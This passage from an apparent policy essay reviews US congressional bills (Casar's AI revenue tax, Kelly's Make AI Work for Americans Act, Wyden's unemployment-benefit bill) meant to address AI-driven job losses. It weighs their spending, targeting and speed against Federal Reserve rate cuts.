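On 7 August, Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the most ambitious of the three bills described here. According to his *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), it would tax large AI companies on their revenue from AI products or on the value of the tokens they sell, whichever is higher. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process and produce.) The money would pay for public jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The tax rate would rise with unemployment,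 so the programme could grow when more people needed work.

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September. According to Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), it would create a federal trust fund for workers and communities, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI. Al Sharpton, a supporter quoted in Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), said it would fund training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Such paid work could help graduates who can't get a first job, a group that many other measures miss.

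On 23 October Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. It would set minimum standards for states' unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. That threshold suits a deep recession better than Cook's scenario. If AI raised unemployment from 4.3 to 5.5 percent and it stayed there, a coder who needed a year to find a job would not get the full 52 weeks.

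All three bills are still proposals, and any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. The parties agree more on collecting information. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported in July that a Republican and a Democratic senator were pushing for better data on how AI affects work. Better data would also help the Fed.

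The sponsors were not responding to Cook. Casar cited layoffs and a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could cause unemployment not seen since the Great Depression. Wyden cited Americans' fear of losing their jobs to AI, and Kelly argued that companies should pay their fair share. Seven months before Cook's speech, Wyden had introduced an earlier bill on jobless benefits, the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

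Policy researchers also had their own starting points. *Proactively Developing and Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* (Lee, Soroushian and colleagues, 2025) set out policy options five months before Cook spoke. Leibenluft wrote a few weeks after her speech but drew his lessons from the history of trade policy.

### Do these policies avoid the Fed's trade-off?

Some of the proposed policies work, but benefits and public jobs also raise spending, as a rate cut does. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that jobless benefits are meant to support the economy in downturns as well as replace lost income. The extra spending helps in a slump, but in a boom without slack it adds to inflation, and the Fed may have to keep interest rates a little higher to offset it.

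However, the amounts are fairly small. Suppose AI puts 2.2 million more people out of work, as in the earlier example, and the government pays each of them $15,000 a year, about what TAA workers received in extended benefits. That would cost $33 billion, or roughly 0.1 percent of US output. If a tax on AI companies funds the payments, they add even less to total spending, because the companies and their owners would have spent some of that money themselves.

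A rate cut that created 2.2 million jobs would have to raise total spending by more than 1 percent, since it works by getting the whole economy to produce more. Creating the same number of public jobs at $50,000 each, including materials, would cost $110 billion, or about a third of 1 percent of output. This is a good argument for Cook's preference for targeted policy, because the government can choose whom it hires, while the Fed can't control who gets the jobs a rate cut creates.

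But a badly designed jobs programme would lose this advantage. Casar's bill would pay for housing and infrastructure, which need electricians and builders. Companies building data centres already compete for those workers, so the programme could push up their pay and leave the coders unemployed. Hiring coders to replace old government software would work better. Child care could also ease the Fed's problem by letting some parents take jobs that employers are struggling to fill. If the tax led AI companies to build fewer data centres, some electricians would be free for other work.

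Placement and wage insurance can lower unemployment with little extra spending, but they would have to operate on a huge scale to lower it much. If one million people a year each found work three months sooner, as older workers did with wage insurance, about 250,000 fewer people would be unemployed at any time, lowering the unemployment rate by about 0.15 percentage points. Reversing the whole 1.3-point rise in the earlier example would require helping almost nine million people a year in the same way, nearly half of all workers laid off by American employers. In practice, these policies might only make the Fed's choice less difficult.

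The benefits per person might also shrink as such a programme grew, because more participants would be competing for the same vacancies. Hyman and colleagues warn that their cost estimates ignore such effects. In Barr's jobless boom scenario, employers have few vacancies, and training and good advice can't create more. Income support would then matter most, whatever the Fed did with interest rates.

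### Speed

The Fed can cut rates in a day, although Kocherlakota estimates that the full effect takes one to two years. A typical WIA trainee needed about eight months to finish a course. The larger difference is the time needed to set up a programme. Congress passed TAA in 1962, but no workers qualified until November 1969.

Existing programmes can help much faster because the job centres are already there, and extra money could pay for more advisers within months. That would be a reasonable first step even before anyone knew whether AI unemployment was structural, because people need help finding work either way, and the government could reduce the funding later if it proved unnecessary. But in 2012, when unemployment was about 8 percent, funding for the WIA programmes was at its lowest in more than a decade, and many areas ran out of money for training.

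Congress could also decide in advance what should happen if unemployment rises to a set level, as Casar and Wyden propose. The government would then not need a new law during a crisis. But if enough displaced workers gave up looking for work, the unemployment rate might never reach that level.
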